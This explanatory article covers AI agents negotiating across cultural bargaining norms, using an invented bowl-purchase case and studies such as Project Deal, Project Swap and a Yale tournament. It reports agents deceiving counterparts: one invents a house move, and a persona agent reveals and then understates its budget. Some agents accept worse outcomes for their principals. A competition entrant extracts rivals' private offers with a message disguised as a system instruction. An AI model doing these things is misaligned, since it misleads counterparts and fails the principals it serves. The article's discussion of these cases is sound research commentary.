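# AI agents that negotiate for people with different cultural bargaining norms

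## What changes when an agent bargains across cultures

A negotiating agent is an AI system that makes and answers offers for a person or organisation, called its principal. Recent agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so they can bargain in ordinary sentences. The person or agent on the other side is called the counterpart.

People who bargain rely on habits that they seldom spell out. In some groups a flat "no" is rude and people give a vague answer to refuse, while in others a vague answer means the matter is still open. Groups also differ over how openly to state what one wants, what split of the money is fair and when a yes becomes binding. A bargaining convention is a shared expectation about how to bargain and what the moves mean. Researchers have long studied clashes between the conventions of human negotiators. An agent complicates these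 clashes because its underlying model has bargaining tendencies from training that neither side chose.

### A purchase of 1,000 bowls

In an invented case, a retailer sends an agent to buy 1,000 ceramic bowls from a pottery. The retailer would pay at most 14 euros a bowl for delivery in 4 weeks and at most 13 for delivery in 8, because it would lose some sales by waiting. The pottery needs at least 12 euros a bowl to deliver in 4 weeks, which would require overtime, but only 9 to deliver in 8. These four figures are reservation prices, the worst prices the parties would accept, and each party knows only its own.

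| Delivery | Buyer pays at most | Seller needs at least | Gain per bowl | Gain on 1,000 bowls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 weeks | €14 | €12 | €2 | €2,000 |
| 8 weeks | €13 | €9 | €4 | €4,000 |

The gap between the two reservation prices is the surplus, the gain that a deal creates over no deal. The price only determines how the two sides split it. At 11 euros and 8 weeks, each side does 2 euros a bowl better than its limit and gains 2,000 euros. At 12 euros and 8 weeks, the retailer gains 1,000 euros and the pottery gains 3,000. The joint gain, which is the sum of the two parties' gains, is 4,000 euros in both deals. With 4-week delivery, it is 2,000 euros at any price the two could agree on.

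Suppose the two sides have nearly settled on delivery in 4 weeks at 13 euros a bowl, which gives each of them 1,000 euros. Waiting until week 8 would cost the retailer 1 euro a bowl and save the pottery 3. Both would therefore do better with the later delivery if the price fell by more than 1 euro but less than 3, to between 10 and 12 euros. Neither side can work this out alone, because the retailer's agent knows what waiting costs the retailer but not what it saves the pottery, and the pottery's agent knows only the reverse. At least one of them has to tell the other how the delay affects its side, or hint at it.

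The two firms' bargaining conventions matter here. The retailer refuses in plain words and takes other people's words at face value. It opens by listing what it wants, thinks an even split of the surplus is fair, and treats a yes in a chat message as binding. The pottery answers an unwelcome proposal with "we will look into it" and expects the other side to understand this as a refusal. It hints at its priorities. Its owner would mention that the kilns are full until next month and leave the buyer to conclude that slower delivery would cost less. The pottery thinks the smaller firm should get the larger share because it needs the money more. It treats a yes as settling the outline of a deal, with the details open until both sides have signed an order.

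Both firms are made up, and their habits could differ this way even if they were in the same country. An agent that applied only the retailer's habits could mistake "we will look into it" for interest and the remarks about the kilns for small talk, then report a closed 4-week deal that the pottery still regards as open. If the pottery later moved the delivery date, the retailer would probably call that a broken promise. Even if nothing went wrong, no one would notice that 2,000 euros of possible gain had been lost.

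### Who is talking to whom

MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* describes a scheme by Jared Curhan of MIT and Jonathan Gratch of Vanderbilt University, in which AI can work in front of a party, beside it, behind it or between the parties. Here, "agent" means AI "in front" of a party, the only kind that makes and answers offers itself. The damage from a misreading depends on who else is in the conversation, and there are three set-ups to distinguish.

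In some negotiations an agent deals directly with a person, as when the retailer's agent writes to the pottery's owner. The owner can take offence, but can also ask what a message meant, or phone and ask to speak to a human.

The pottery also sends an agent, so the two agents negotiate with each other. The people they represent still approve the terms and can call each other when something looks odd.

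When the principals never speak, everything one firm learns about the other passes through their two agents. If one agent mistakes a polite refusal for agreement, nobody is there to correct it until the ordered bowls fail to arrive.

Findings from one set-up may not carry over to another. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran a competition between AI agents at MIT, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). One successful entrant got private information out of other agents by sending them a message disguised as a system instruction, which asked them to list their offers from opening to final. This tactic would be very unlikely to work on a human counterpart, such as the owner of a pottery.

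There is one well-documented case of agents trading real goods without consulting their principals. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company set up a week-long market among 69 of its own employees. Its model Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and agents then haggled on the office's Slack channels. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. No agent went back to its person for approval, and the people met afterwards to hand over the goods. (The company added that this is not how it thinks agents should be deployed.)

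In parallel runs of the same market, Anthropic varied the model behind each agent. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when the stronger model represented the seller and $38 when the weaker one did, with the same buyer and seller both times. People rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where the midpoint, 4, means fair to both sides. Such evidence from real principals is rare, but these were volunteers from a single San Francisco office, so the pilot was not designed to show what happens when bargaining conventions clash. It does suggest that people who leave everything to agents may be unable to tell a poor deal from a good one, and a principal who doesn't know the other side's conventions has even less to go on.

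An agent can also fail to learn what its own principal wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which agents traded books for employees across six offices, each participant chatted with Claude for five minutes and separately ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they had not learned enough about the preferences of the people they represented.

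### Where agents already negotiate, and how well

Large companies were the first to use negotiating agents, and consumers are far behind. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use agents for supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), and the trade publication PYMNTS adds in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) that the terms are binding. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday this year, the payment company Stripe recorded just $20 million in orders placed by AI agents, Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments over the same days a year earlier. The agents' orders were purchases, which did not necessarily involve bargaining.

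How well agents bargain is better documented, though mostly in simulation. On December 5, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) relayed a Yale announcement about a contest among five leading models, without naming the models or the winner. The study is almost certainly *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), an April paper by Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, because the university, the number of models and the number of negotiations all match.

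Each of the five models played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 product listings. In 400 of these, a deal could benefit both sides. In the other 200, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so the right result was no deal. OpenAI's o3 did best, taking an average of 47.2% of the surplus as buyer and 77.0% as seller. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded fastest as a buyer, took 24.3% as buyer and closed the fewest deals. Of the 4,000 euros in the bowls case, o3 would get about 1,890 euros as buyer and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 970. All five models date from 2025 and are well behind the current ones, but newer models differ too. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max in 1,440 negotiations, all of which ended in agreement, and concluded that a model's advantage depends on its opponent.

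Every buyer and seller in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* was a language model, as in the Yale tournament. The evidence on agents negotiating against people is thinner but similar. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark built from business-school cases, found that several agents match or exceed top business-school students. Agents do worse when a deal has more than one dimension. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), they nearly always reached a contract, within three to seven rounds on average, but routinely missed trade-offs that would have improved it, as an agent does when it settles for 4-week bowls.

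These results show that models have their own bargaining styles, though none of them tests what happens when conventions clash. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost and then lowered its price. A seller that did the same with the 8-week bowls would open at about 27 euros. The models in the tournament mostly kept negotiating after such an opening, but a firm that took it as an insult might not, and Bergemann and colleagues had no such firm in their sample. Harshness can backfire even among agents. MIT Sloan reports that in the MIT competition, other agents routinely walked away from an entrant whose designer had told it to use ruthless tactics, and that warm agents consistently did better.

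### Dignity, face and honor

In 2011, the psychologists Angela Leung and Dov Cohen set out an influential explanation for why one person might shrug at a low offer and another resent it, based on where people think their worth comes from.

In a dignity culture, a person's worth is internal and nobody can take it away, so a refusal is mostly information about the deal. In a face culture, worth depends on how others see a person. A blunt refusal or demand can threaten someone's face, which is the public standing they claim in an exchange. In an honor culture, people claim worth for themselves, but others must also grant it, and people can lose some of it if they leave an insult unanswered. Researchers usually associate dignity with Western countries, face with East Asia, and honor with regions such as the Middle East.

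The distinction between direct and indirect communication is a separate one, about wording. A direct speaker puts the message in the words, while an indirect speaker means something different from the literal words and leaves the listener to infer it from the situation or from what was left out. Protecting face is one reason to be indirect, but the pottery's owner might also keep quiet about the kilns to avoid looking desperate for slow delivery.

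People's answers give some support to the division into dignity, face and honor cultures. Yao, Ramirez-Marin and colleagues (2017), in *A Measurement Model for Dignity, Face, and Honor Cultural Norms*, built a measure of the three sets of norms and tested it on participants from 26 cultures. The measure distinguished people from the three cultural regions and accounted for differences in their norms for using negotiation strategies. Aslani, Ramirez‐Marin and colleagues (2016), in *Dignity, face, and honor cultures*, studied how people negotiate rather than just their norms, comparing the aspirations, strategies and outcomes of negotiators in countries that illustrate the three types.

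### Why nationality is a weak guide to a person

An agent that sets its style by looking up the counterpart's country may miss differences in how people bargain. The best-known tables for this purpose go back to Geert Hofstede, whose 1980 book compared countries by their average work-related values, such as individualism. Yao and colleagues point out that frameworks like his do not distinguish face cultures from honor cultures, so an agent that relied on such scores could not anticipate any difference in how the two bargain. This is a serious problem for choosing an agent's style, though it does not show that value scores are useless for predicting negotiation.

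A better table would still hold averages. Suppose two equally large countries differ in how indirectly people speak, and the difference between the countries accounts for a tenth of all the variation among their inhabitants (a figure assumed for illustration). If the scores in each country follow bell curves of the same width, a random person from the more indirect country will be more indirect than a random person from the other only about 68% of the time. An agent that judged by nationality alone would get the comparison wrong in nearly a third of cases.

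The relative importance of group and individual differences also depends on the trait. In *Is an Emphasis on Dignity, Honor and Face more an Attribute*, Smith, Easterbrook and colleagues (2021) used multilevel analysis to separate effects between individuals from effects between whole samples, and found both. The dignity measure showed more effects at the individual level, while differences between samples mattered relatively more for face. So a counterpart's background is probably a somewhat better clue to concerns about face than to concerns about dignity, though even for face it only indicates what is typical of the group.

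A country score also leaves out a person's own experience and relationships. The pottery's owner may have sold to foreign chains for twenty years and picked up their bluntness, or may speak plainly to old customers and carefully to new ones. The retailer's agent should treat nationality as at most a first guess and drop it once it has better evidence, such as earlier letters from the pottery. If no offer followed the last three times the pottery wrote "we will look into it", the agent can learn more about this counterpart from that pattern than from any national average.

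## Taking the principal's instructions and choosing whose conventions to follow

The retailer's agent has to learn what the retailer wants before it writes to the pottery, and people tend to leave things out. In Project Deal, the market in Anthropic's San Francisco office, each person's interview took under ten minutes and had to cover their goods, prices and preferred negotiating style. One agent then bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which suited his taste but which he probably would not have bought himself.

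Another participant, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. Anthropic reports that the agent advertised for a bike, saying it had "up to $100 burnin' a hole in my pocket", which was Rowan's entire budget. It then told a seller that it didn't have much. This was a joke among colleagues, but the cowboy style led the agent to reveal its budget and then understate it. Another agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, invented a recent house move. If the retailer's agent invented a cheaper rival supplier in the same way, it would be lying to the pottery in the retailer's name.

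### A mandate for the bowls

A mandate sets out what the agent should try to get and what it may do to get it. The retailer's could be short:

> Buy 1,000 ceramic bowls from the pottery. Pay at most €14 a bowl for delivery in 4 weeks, or €13 for delivery in 8. Keep both figures to yourself. Waiting until week 8 costs us €1 a bowl, so take the later date if it lowers the price by more than that. You may say that we could wait for the right price. We would like to buy from this pottery again, so you may give up as much as €300 of our gain to stay on good terms with its owner. You may agree on a price and a delivery date within these limits, but do not promise future orders, exclusivity or payment in advance. Never say anything false, including about rival offers, deadlines or the most we would pay. We write short messages and refuse in plain words. These are only habits, and you may change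 them to suit the owner. Ask us before going on if the pottery proposes another quantity or date, or if you cannot tell whether it has refused.

Many buyers would give only a maximum price, such as "at most €14". The agent would then have no reason to ask about later delivery, because it would not have been told that the retailer can wait four weeks at a cost of only €1 a bowl. The €300 is the value the retailer puts on the relationship, and on an 8-week order it lets the agent settle at €11.30 a bowl when it might have got €11. The permission to agree on terms leaves open what counts as a binding yes, which the two firms see differently.

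The retailer also has to separate its values from its manners, which it may never have done before. One test is whether it would mind the agent doing the opposite with a counterpart who expected that. The retailer wouldn't mind the agent sending a long, courteous letter to someone who likes them, so brevity is a manner. Honesty is a value, because the retailer would object to a bluff even if the pottery's owner assumed that every buyer bluffs. Its belief in an even split is harder to classify, because giving way on that costs money. The €300 figure, which only the retailer can supply, is a partial answer.

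A written mandate doesn't guarantee that the agent has understood it. After the book exchange in Project Swap, the researchers suggested that agents may need something like a broker's licence exam, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client, according to Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid. The retailer could run a small test of this kind itself by asking the agent to choose between pairs of deals. Given 4 weeks at 12 euros or 8 weeks at 11.50, the agent should take the earlier delivery, which leaves the retailer 2 euros a bowl below its limit instead of 1.50. An agent that picks the lower price has missed the point about waiting. (If the agent will bargain in another language, the retailer should repeat the test there, since the same instruction can have a different effect.)

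### Whose conventions should govern

The agent should interpret the pottery's messages by the pottery's conventions, as far as it knows them. When the pottery writes "we will look into it", the meaning of those words depends on the pottery's habits, even if the retailer would have meant something else by them. The agent can choose whose conventions to follow only in its own conduct.

In *Negotiating with "Romans"* (1994), the management scholar Stephen Weiss advised human negotiators to make that choice based on how well each side knows the other's culture. When neither knows much, he suggested hiring an agent or adviser, or bringing in a mediator. A negotiator who knows little about a well-informed counterpart's culture can try to get the counterpart to follow the negotiator's own "script", the expected course of a negotiation. One who knows the other culture well can follow the counterpart's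 script. With moderate knowledge, a negotiator can adapt in part, or the two sides can both adjust. When each knows the other's culture well, they can improvise their own approach.

This framework is meant for practitioners and is not an experimental result. It is awkward to apply to a language model, because a model can write in the style of almost any country and still be unable to interpret this pottery's wording. A better test of familiarity would be to show the agent the pottery's old letters with the outcomes removed and see whether it can identify which vague answers turned out to be refusals.

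If the agent keeps to the retailer's conventions, the retailer can check every message, because the agent writes as the retailer's staff would, and the pottery gets an accurate impression of its customer. A plain "13 euros is too much for us" will probably do no harm if the pottery's owner has dealt with foreign chains for twenty years, but if the owner has mostly sold to neighbours, it could end talks over a deal worth 4,000 euros to the two firms together.

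Following the pottery's conventions lowers that risk. The owner gets the kind of letter a considerate local buyer would send and can refuse without embarrassment. But the agent may have guessed the conventions wrong, or the pottery may be adapting too. If the retailer's agent starts refusing with "we will look into it" just as the owner decides to take foreigners at their word, the owner will mistake a refusal for a promise. The retailer could also misread its own agent's letters. And the pottery's conventions include the view that the smaller firm should get the larger share. An agent that adopted this view along with the polite phrases might pay 12 euros a bowl instead of 11 for 8-week delivery. That would cost the retailer an extra 1,000 euros, which the agent should not concede just to be polite.

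Some experimental evidence from people supports adapting partway to the other side's conventions. In *When in Rome?* (1991), June Francis had Americans judge Asian businesspeople who adapted to American habits not at all, moderately or substantially. The Americans responded better to moderate adaptation than to none, but substantial adaptation brought no such benefit. The experiment tested how people receive a foreign visitor, not how much money the parties make, and it covered only one direction of adaptation, so it doesn't show how far a European retailer should adapt when dealing with a pottery somewhere else. It is also unknown whether people would respond the same way to an AI agent that adapts, since they may see its courtesy as a setting rather than an effort.

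Some conventions also have no clear halfway point. An agent can be somewhat formal or write letters of medium length, but a yes can't be half binding. A refusal halfway between "no" and "we will look into it" would be something like "this may be difficult at present", which could confuse both firms.

An explicit neutral procedure works better for refusals and commitments. The agent could propose at the start that each side answer every offer with "accept", "decline" or "suggest a change", and that nothing is final until both have confirmed a written order. Neither side would then have to guess what the other meant. A fixed form may even make refusing easier for the pottery's owner, who can choose "decline" instead of composing a blunt sentence. But asking people to spell everything out is a direct speaker's habit, so the procedure is less neutral than it looks. The owner may find it cold,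 or go on writing "we will look into it" in the comments field.

The retailer would probably do best to mix these approaches. Its agent can keep the retailer's values, adapt its tone moderately and propose a procedure only for points where a misunderstanding would be expensive. This recommendation comes from reasoning about the case, because no experiment has compared the four approaches with agents bargaining for real principals.

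### Letting agents work out the rules themselves

If both firms send agents, the agents could agree on common guidelines before they bargain. They could start from the method Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*. The researchers trained agents to give answers typical of eight countries, including Iraq, the US, China and Denmark, using about 150,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs based on the World Values Survey. Pairs of these agents then looked for compromises on contested questions from value surveys.

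Each agent starts with a few guidelines that express its country's core values. In every round, an algorithm looks for an equilibrium, a weighting of the guidelines on each side that neither agent could improve for itself by changing its own weights. Each agent then proposes the new guideline that would score best against the other's current position. The process stops when no new proposal raises either side's score, which is

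score = α × consistency + β × acceptance + γ × novelty

Consistency is how closely a proposal resembles the agent's original position, acceptance is how closely it resembles the other side's guidelines, and novelty penalises repetition. The experiments weighted the three 5:5:2. The method averaged 84% on a separate measure of how far the compromise brought the two agents together, compared with about 40% for two simpler methods. The agents also preserved slightly more of their original values, 56% compared with 50%.

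These scores come from simulated agents and depend on how models process text. A sentence can be close in wording to the other side's position and still contradict it. "A vague answer means no" and "a vague answer does not mean no" would probably score as very similar, though whether the pottery has refused could depend on which is true. A later version, *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), added large studies with people and again found better and more balanced compromises.

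Even so, compromising on a survey question differs from commercial bargaining. The agents had no secret price limits and nothing to gain from a rule that favoured their side, whereas a retailer's agent might push to treat any yes as final because that suits the retailer. The agents also represented whole countries, so guidelines that satisfied both might fit neither this retailer nor this pottery.

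### What style instructions do to results

Principals often give instructions about tone, such as "be friendly" or "drive a hard bargain". The largest test of such instructions is a competition at MIT, for which Vaccaro and colleagues recruited 278 people from over 40 countries to write instructions for AI agents. The 451 agents held 180,098 negotiations and, in the final round, bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and sympathetic to the other side's needs) and for dominance (being firm and pressing one's own needs).

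Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, and their counterparts were more satisfied. In completed deals, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones.

A warm agent can gain more on average than a hard one even if it gains less on each order it closes. Suppose a warm agent closes 9 in 10 bowl orders and gains the retailer 1,800 euros on each, while a hard one closes 7 in 10 and gains 2,200. The warm agent averages 1,620 euros per attempt and the hard one 1,540. If the hard agent closed 8 in 10, it would average 1,760 and be the better choice. So the right tone depends on how readily this counterpart walks away.

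The evidence that warmth is linked to reaching deals is strong, with a p-value below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect. The evidence that dominant agents earned more points in completed deals is weaker, with a p-value of 0.026. Neither p-value measures the size of the effect. The designers also chose how warm to make their agents, so the warmer agents may have been better designed in other ways too. The agent that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations was instructed to prepare thoroughly by ranking its goals, setting a walk-away point and considering what the other side might want. Its counterparts also gave it the second-highest satisfaction rating of any agent.

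Project Deal gives a reason to doubt that tone matters much, because the price a person named in that market seems to have mattered more than the tone they asked for. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less either.

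The MIT competition provides little evidence about negotiating with counterparts from other cultures. Its designers came from many countries, but the experiment did not give agents different bargaining conventions and compare the results. Its warm agents asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and used more positive language. The pottery's owner might welcome that, or might find the questions intrusive and the thanks excessive from a stranger. AI agents also produced the satisfaction ratings. In a validation study, these ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.576, so they account for about a third of the variation in people's ratings. Every negotiation was a single encounter, so the results don't show how much goodwill would help the retailer when it returns to buy more bowls.

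### What the agent owes the other side

An agent that serves its principal well can still treat the counterpart badly. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had been consulting law firms about this. According to Colliander, two people familiar with the matter said the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. Anthropic has also considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules, a person close to the company said. Other open questions are how often an agent should check in with its principal and how suspicious it should be of other agents. A Chinese account of the report, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), adds that the company is studying what norms models should follow when they negotiate with each other.

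Anthropic declined to comment on the talks, but it wrote in the Project Deal report that policy and legal frameworks for agents that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". According to Colliander, the Project Swap report compares agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their customers. This duty is to the client and doesn't settle what an agent owes the other side.

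Project Swap tested whether agents get worse results for their principals when they also consider other people. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half to help everyone, not just their own principals, get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moving from Anthropic's cheapest model to the stronger Opus made about six times as much difference. 凤凰网 reports that some of the cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their own principals had ranked lower. That is a small sacrifice among colleagues swapping books, but more is at stake in a deal for 1,000 bowls. The retailer should therefore decide how much its agent may give away, as it does with the €300 limit in the mandate.

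Lawyers' rules may also be a poor model for bargaining across cultures. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to knowingly make false statements of material fact to others, but the official commentary ordinarily exempts statements about what settlement a client would accept, because negotiators conventionally don't take them as fact. A lawyer for the retailer might therefore claim that it would never pay more than 10 euros for 8-week delivery, expecting the other side to discount the claim. If the pottery's owner didn't share that convention, they might believe the claim and sell at 10 euros, in which case the retailer would gain 3,000 euros and the pottery 1,000.

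## Checking that instructions work the same way in another language

The retailer's mandate sets the most the agent may pay, but the language of the conversation can affect the price it agrees to within that limit. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, given the text so far. Unless its developers have added a separate pricing program, it generates its offers the same way it generates the polite phrases around them. The text likely to follow Korean differs from the text likely to follow English, so switching languages can change the price offered as well as the wording.

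Cross-language consistency means that an instruction has the same effect on an agent's bargaining in every language. Anyone who tests an agent in English and then uses it to negotiate in another language is relying on this consistency. The evidence so far suggests that users shouldn't take it for granted. That evidence comes from language models bargaining with each other, so it doesn't describe how Korean or Indian people bargain.

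### The same sale in English and Korean

The most direct test, *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026), appeared in November. It ran each of 12 sales from a collection based on Craigslist, the American classified-ads site, in both languages. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash played both buyer and seller. Each side had a private target price, with the seller's higher than the buyer's. The seller opened at the listed price, and the two took turns for up to 16 messages.

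The researchers gave the buyer one of three personas. They instructed the cooperative buyer to concede readily and reach a deal quickly, and the headstrong buyer to hold to its target and concede slowly and reluctantly. They gave the neutral buyer no instruction about style. In half the runs, they also told the seller that it needed cash quickly. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 432 negotiations, and dropped two English ones because they could not parse the output.

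The agents reached a deal in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones. Korean had the higher rate in 11 of the 12 sales, and in the twelfth every negotiation succeeded in both languages. The gap depended heavily on the persona:

| Buyer's persona | Deals in English | Deals in Korean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Neutral | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |

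Telling the buyer to be headstrong raised the share of deals by 9 percentage points in English but lowered it by 14 in Korean, compared with giving no instruction. A principal who had tested the instruction only in English would have wrongly expected it to increase deals in Korean too.

The buyers' opening offers were nearly the same in both languages, differing by 0.024 of the span between the two targets. Later in the negotiation, sellers conceded more in Korean, by 0.349 of the span, and buyers conceded less, by 0.086. If the retailer were aiming for 10 euros a bowl with 8-week delivery and the pottery for 12, the span would be 2 euros, and the extra concession by the pottery's agent would cost the pottery about 70 cents a bowl, or 700 euros on the order.

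Part of the gap in deals comes from the buyer's odd behaviour in English. When the buyer was neutral and the seller was in no hurry, only 4 of 36 English negotiations succeeded. In 28 of the 36, the buyer treated its target as a hard limit and walked away, typically within eight turns. In Korean, the buyer walked away in 13 of 36. Eom and Khandwekar therefore warn that the size of the overall gap is specific to this model and prompt. The retailer's mandate should avoid this problem because it states a maximum for each delivery date. A principal who writes only "aim for 11 euros" should also say how far past that price the agent may go.

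A repeat with another model, Qwen3.7 Flash, gave weaker support. Its agents reached a deal in 34.7% of English negotiations and 48.6% of Korean ones, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from zero to 28.7 percentage points. Sellers again conceded more in Korean than in English, by 0.121 of the span. In 12 of the runs meant to be in Korean, the agents wrote only in English.

The model also mattered. Under identical instructions, cooperative buyers reached a deal in 98.6% of English negotiations when Gemini played both sides and 48.6% when Qwen did. Anyone who changes their agent's model should therefore repeat any language check.

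### Why prices in completed deals mislead

On a scale where 0 is the buyer's target and 1 is the seller's, the average agreed price was 0.513 in English and 0.263 in Korean. For the bowls, that would be about 11.03 and 10.53 euros. These averages include only completed deals, and the language also changed which negotiations ended in a deal, so we can't conclude from them that bargaining in Korean saves a buyer 50 cents a bowl.

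Comparing average prices across languages can mislead. Suppose the retailer's agent approaches ten potteries about 8-week orders in each of two languages. In the first language, it makes deals with only the three cheapest, at 10.20 euros a bowl. In the second, it makes the same three deals and five more at 11 euros, which raises the average price to 10.70 and makes the second language look worse. But the retailer would have paid up to 13 euros a bowl, so if it has a use for all the bowls, it gains 18,400 euros in the second language and 8,400 in the first.

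Comparing only average prices can hide a difference between languages. When neutral buyers in the experiment faced sellers in no hurry, the average price was almost the same in English (0.270) and Korean (0.251), but the Korean agents closed 18 deals and the English agents closed 4.

Eom and Khandwekar use the prices only to describe the deals that happened. Their figures for cooperative buyers allow a cleaner comparison, because nearly all of those negotiations succeeded in both languages. With sellers in no hurry, these buyers paid 0.939 in English and 0.704 in Korean. With sellers who needed cash, they paid 0.751 and 0.428. So Korean prices were lower even where failed talks could hardly have distorted the average, and a check that looked only at the share of deals would have found no difference at all. (The English price of 0.939 is also a warning about the word "cooperative". On the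 bowls, such a buyer would pay 11.88 euros when the seller was hoping for 12.)

The average gain per attempt is the better measure, as it is with the warm and hard agents. In the example of the ten potteries, it is 840 euros in one language and 1,840 euros in the other.

### English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati

Results for Indian languages suggest that agents do not simply become more agreeable outside English, a change that a principal could allow for. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play three kinds of game. The later version of the paper covers 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. In the ultimatum game, one agent proposes how to divide $100, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything.

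The researchers repeated this game with the instructions written in the language of play:

| Language | Acceptance rate | Average opening offer | Average total for both players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 91.9% | $42.75 | $98.33 |
| Hindi | 83.7% | $46.00 | $95.50 |
| Gujarati | 75.3% | $44.55 | $89.72 |
| Punjabi | 68.9% | $41.12 | $88.89 |

When researchers test many differences, a few will look real by chance, so they apply a correction that requires stronger evidence for each. All three differences in acceptance between English and the other languages remained statistically significant after this correction. The higher opening offers in Hindi and Gujarati also remained significant, but the lower ones in Punjabi did not. In Punjabi, most of the loss fell on the player responding to the proposal, who received $27 on average, compared with $37 in English.

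The results were less stable with two other wordings of the prompt. Acceptance was again clearly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, but the Hindi gap was no longer significant after correction. Opening offers did not differ significantly from English in any language with one wording, and with the other, only the Punjabi offers did, and they were lower. The lower acceptance in Gujarati and Punjabi is therefore the most dependable result for this game.

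In another game, agents exchanged two kinds of resources. The paper's first version reported an average trade of 16.6 units in English, 18.3 in Punjabi, 18.6 in Hindi and 19.6 in Gujarati, and described the larger trades as richer exploration. But the game scored players by how many units they held at the end, and the two scores added up to 60 in every language, so the larger trades produced no joint gain.

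The first version also reported a price-bargaining game. Sellers captured 6.9 of a 20-unit surplus in English and 11.1 in Punjabi. In the experiment with Gemini, Korean had instead helped buyers.

The design has two weaknesses. First, the models it tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all date from 2024 or earlier. In English, GPT-3.5 Turbo sold at an average loss of 7.5 to 12.1 units, depending on its opponent, which no principal would tolerate today. Second, in the main experiment, the prompts for the Indian languages told the agent to bargain only in that language and added "Negotiate accordingly." That sentence, which the English prompt lacked, may have led the models to act out a stereotype. If so, the results partly measure the effect of naming the language.

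The first version of *The Language of Bargaining* made much stronger claims than the later one. It also tested Marwadi, the language of a community known in India for trading, and attributed the high profits of Marwadi-speaking sellers to a stereotype in the training data. It concluded that language could shift outcomes more than changing the model. This is plausible, since *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) cites other work in which the two effects were sometimes similar in size. But the later abstract leaves out Marwadi and claims only that language choice "is correlated to negotiation outcomes", which is all the evidence supports.

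### What might cause the differences

Eom and Khandwekar translated the instructions along with the conversation, and the buyer and seller always used the same language. Their design therefore can't separate the effect of a Korean instruction from that of a Korean conversation, or a change in the seller from a change in the buyer.

Translation can make an instruction stronger or weaker. The English prompt for hurried sellers was "You need the cash quickly." The Korean one is closer to "You urgently need cash." Adding this sentence raised the deal rate by about 22 percentage points in English and 38 in Korean, as one would expect if the Korean sentence were stronger. However, the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant after correction, so it may be due to chance.

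Translated instructions about style or urgency can't explain all of the difference between English and Korean. Neutral buyers and unhurried sellers received no such instructions, yet they closed 4 deals in English and 18 in Korean. Their prompts did state the target price in the language of the conversation, and the Korean phrase for "target price" may read as less strict. A better experiment would vary the languages of the model's input, reasoning and output separately, as in the study of costs planned in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026).

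Models may also be less skilled in some languages. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2026) tested models on three cooperative and bargaining games in English, German and Italian, with each model playing against itself. Letting GPT-5 reason before answering raised its average score from 61.1 to 92.5 out of 100, at almost four times the cost. With reasoning on, it scored 95.2 in English, 94.1 in German and 88.1 in Italian. Some gaps were wider in single games. In one where players divide a set of items, Claude 4 scored 94.4 in English and 80.3 in German.

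Hakimov and colleagues also found that models with public weights nearly always reasoned in English, even when negotiating in German or Italian. Claude 4 mostly reasoned in the language of the game. This makes it harder to say what language an agent is working in. The scores don't show who conceded. In the competitive version of the item game, a split gets full marks if neither player could do better without the other doing worse, so an agent could give away nearly everything and still score well.

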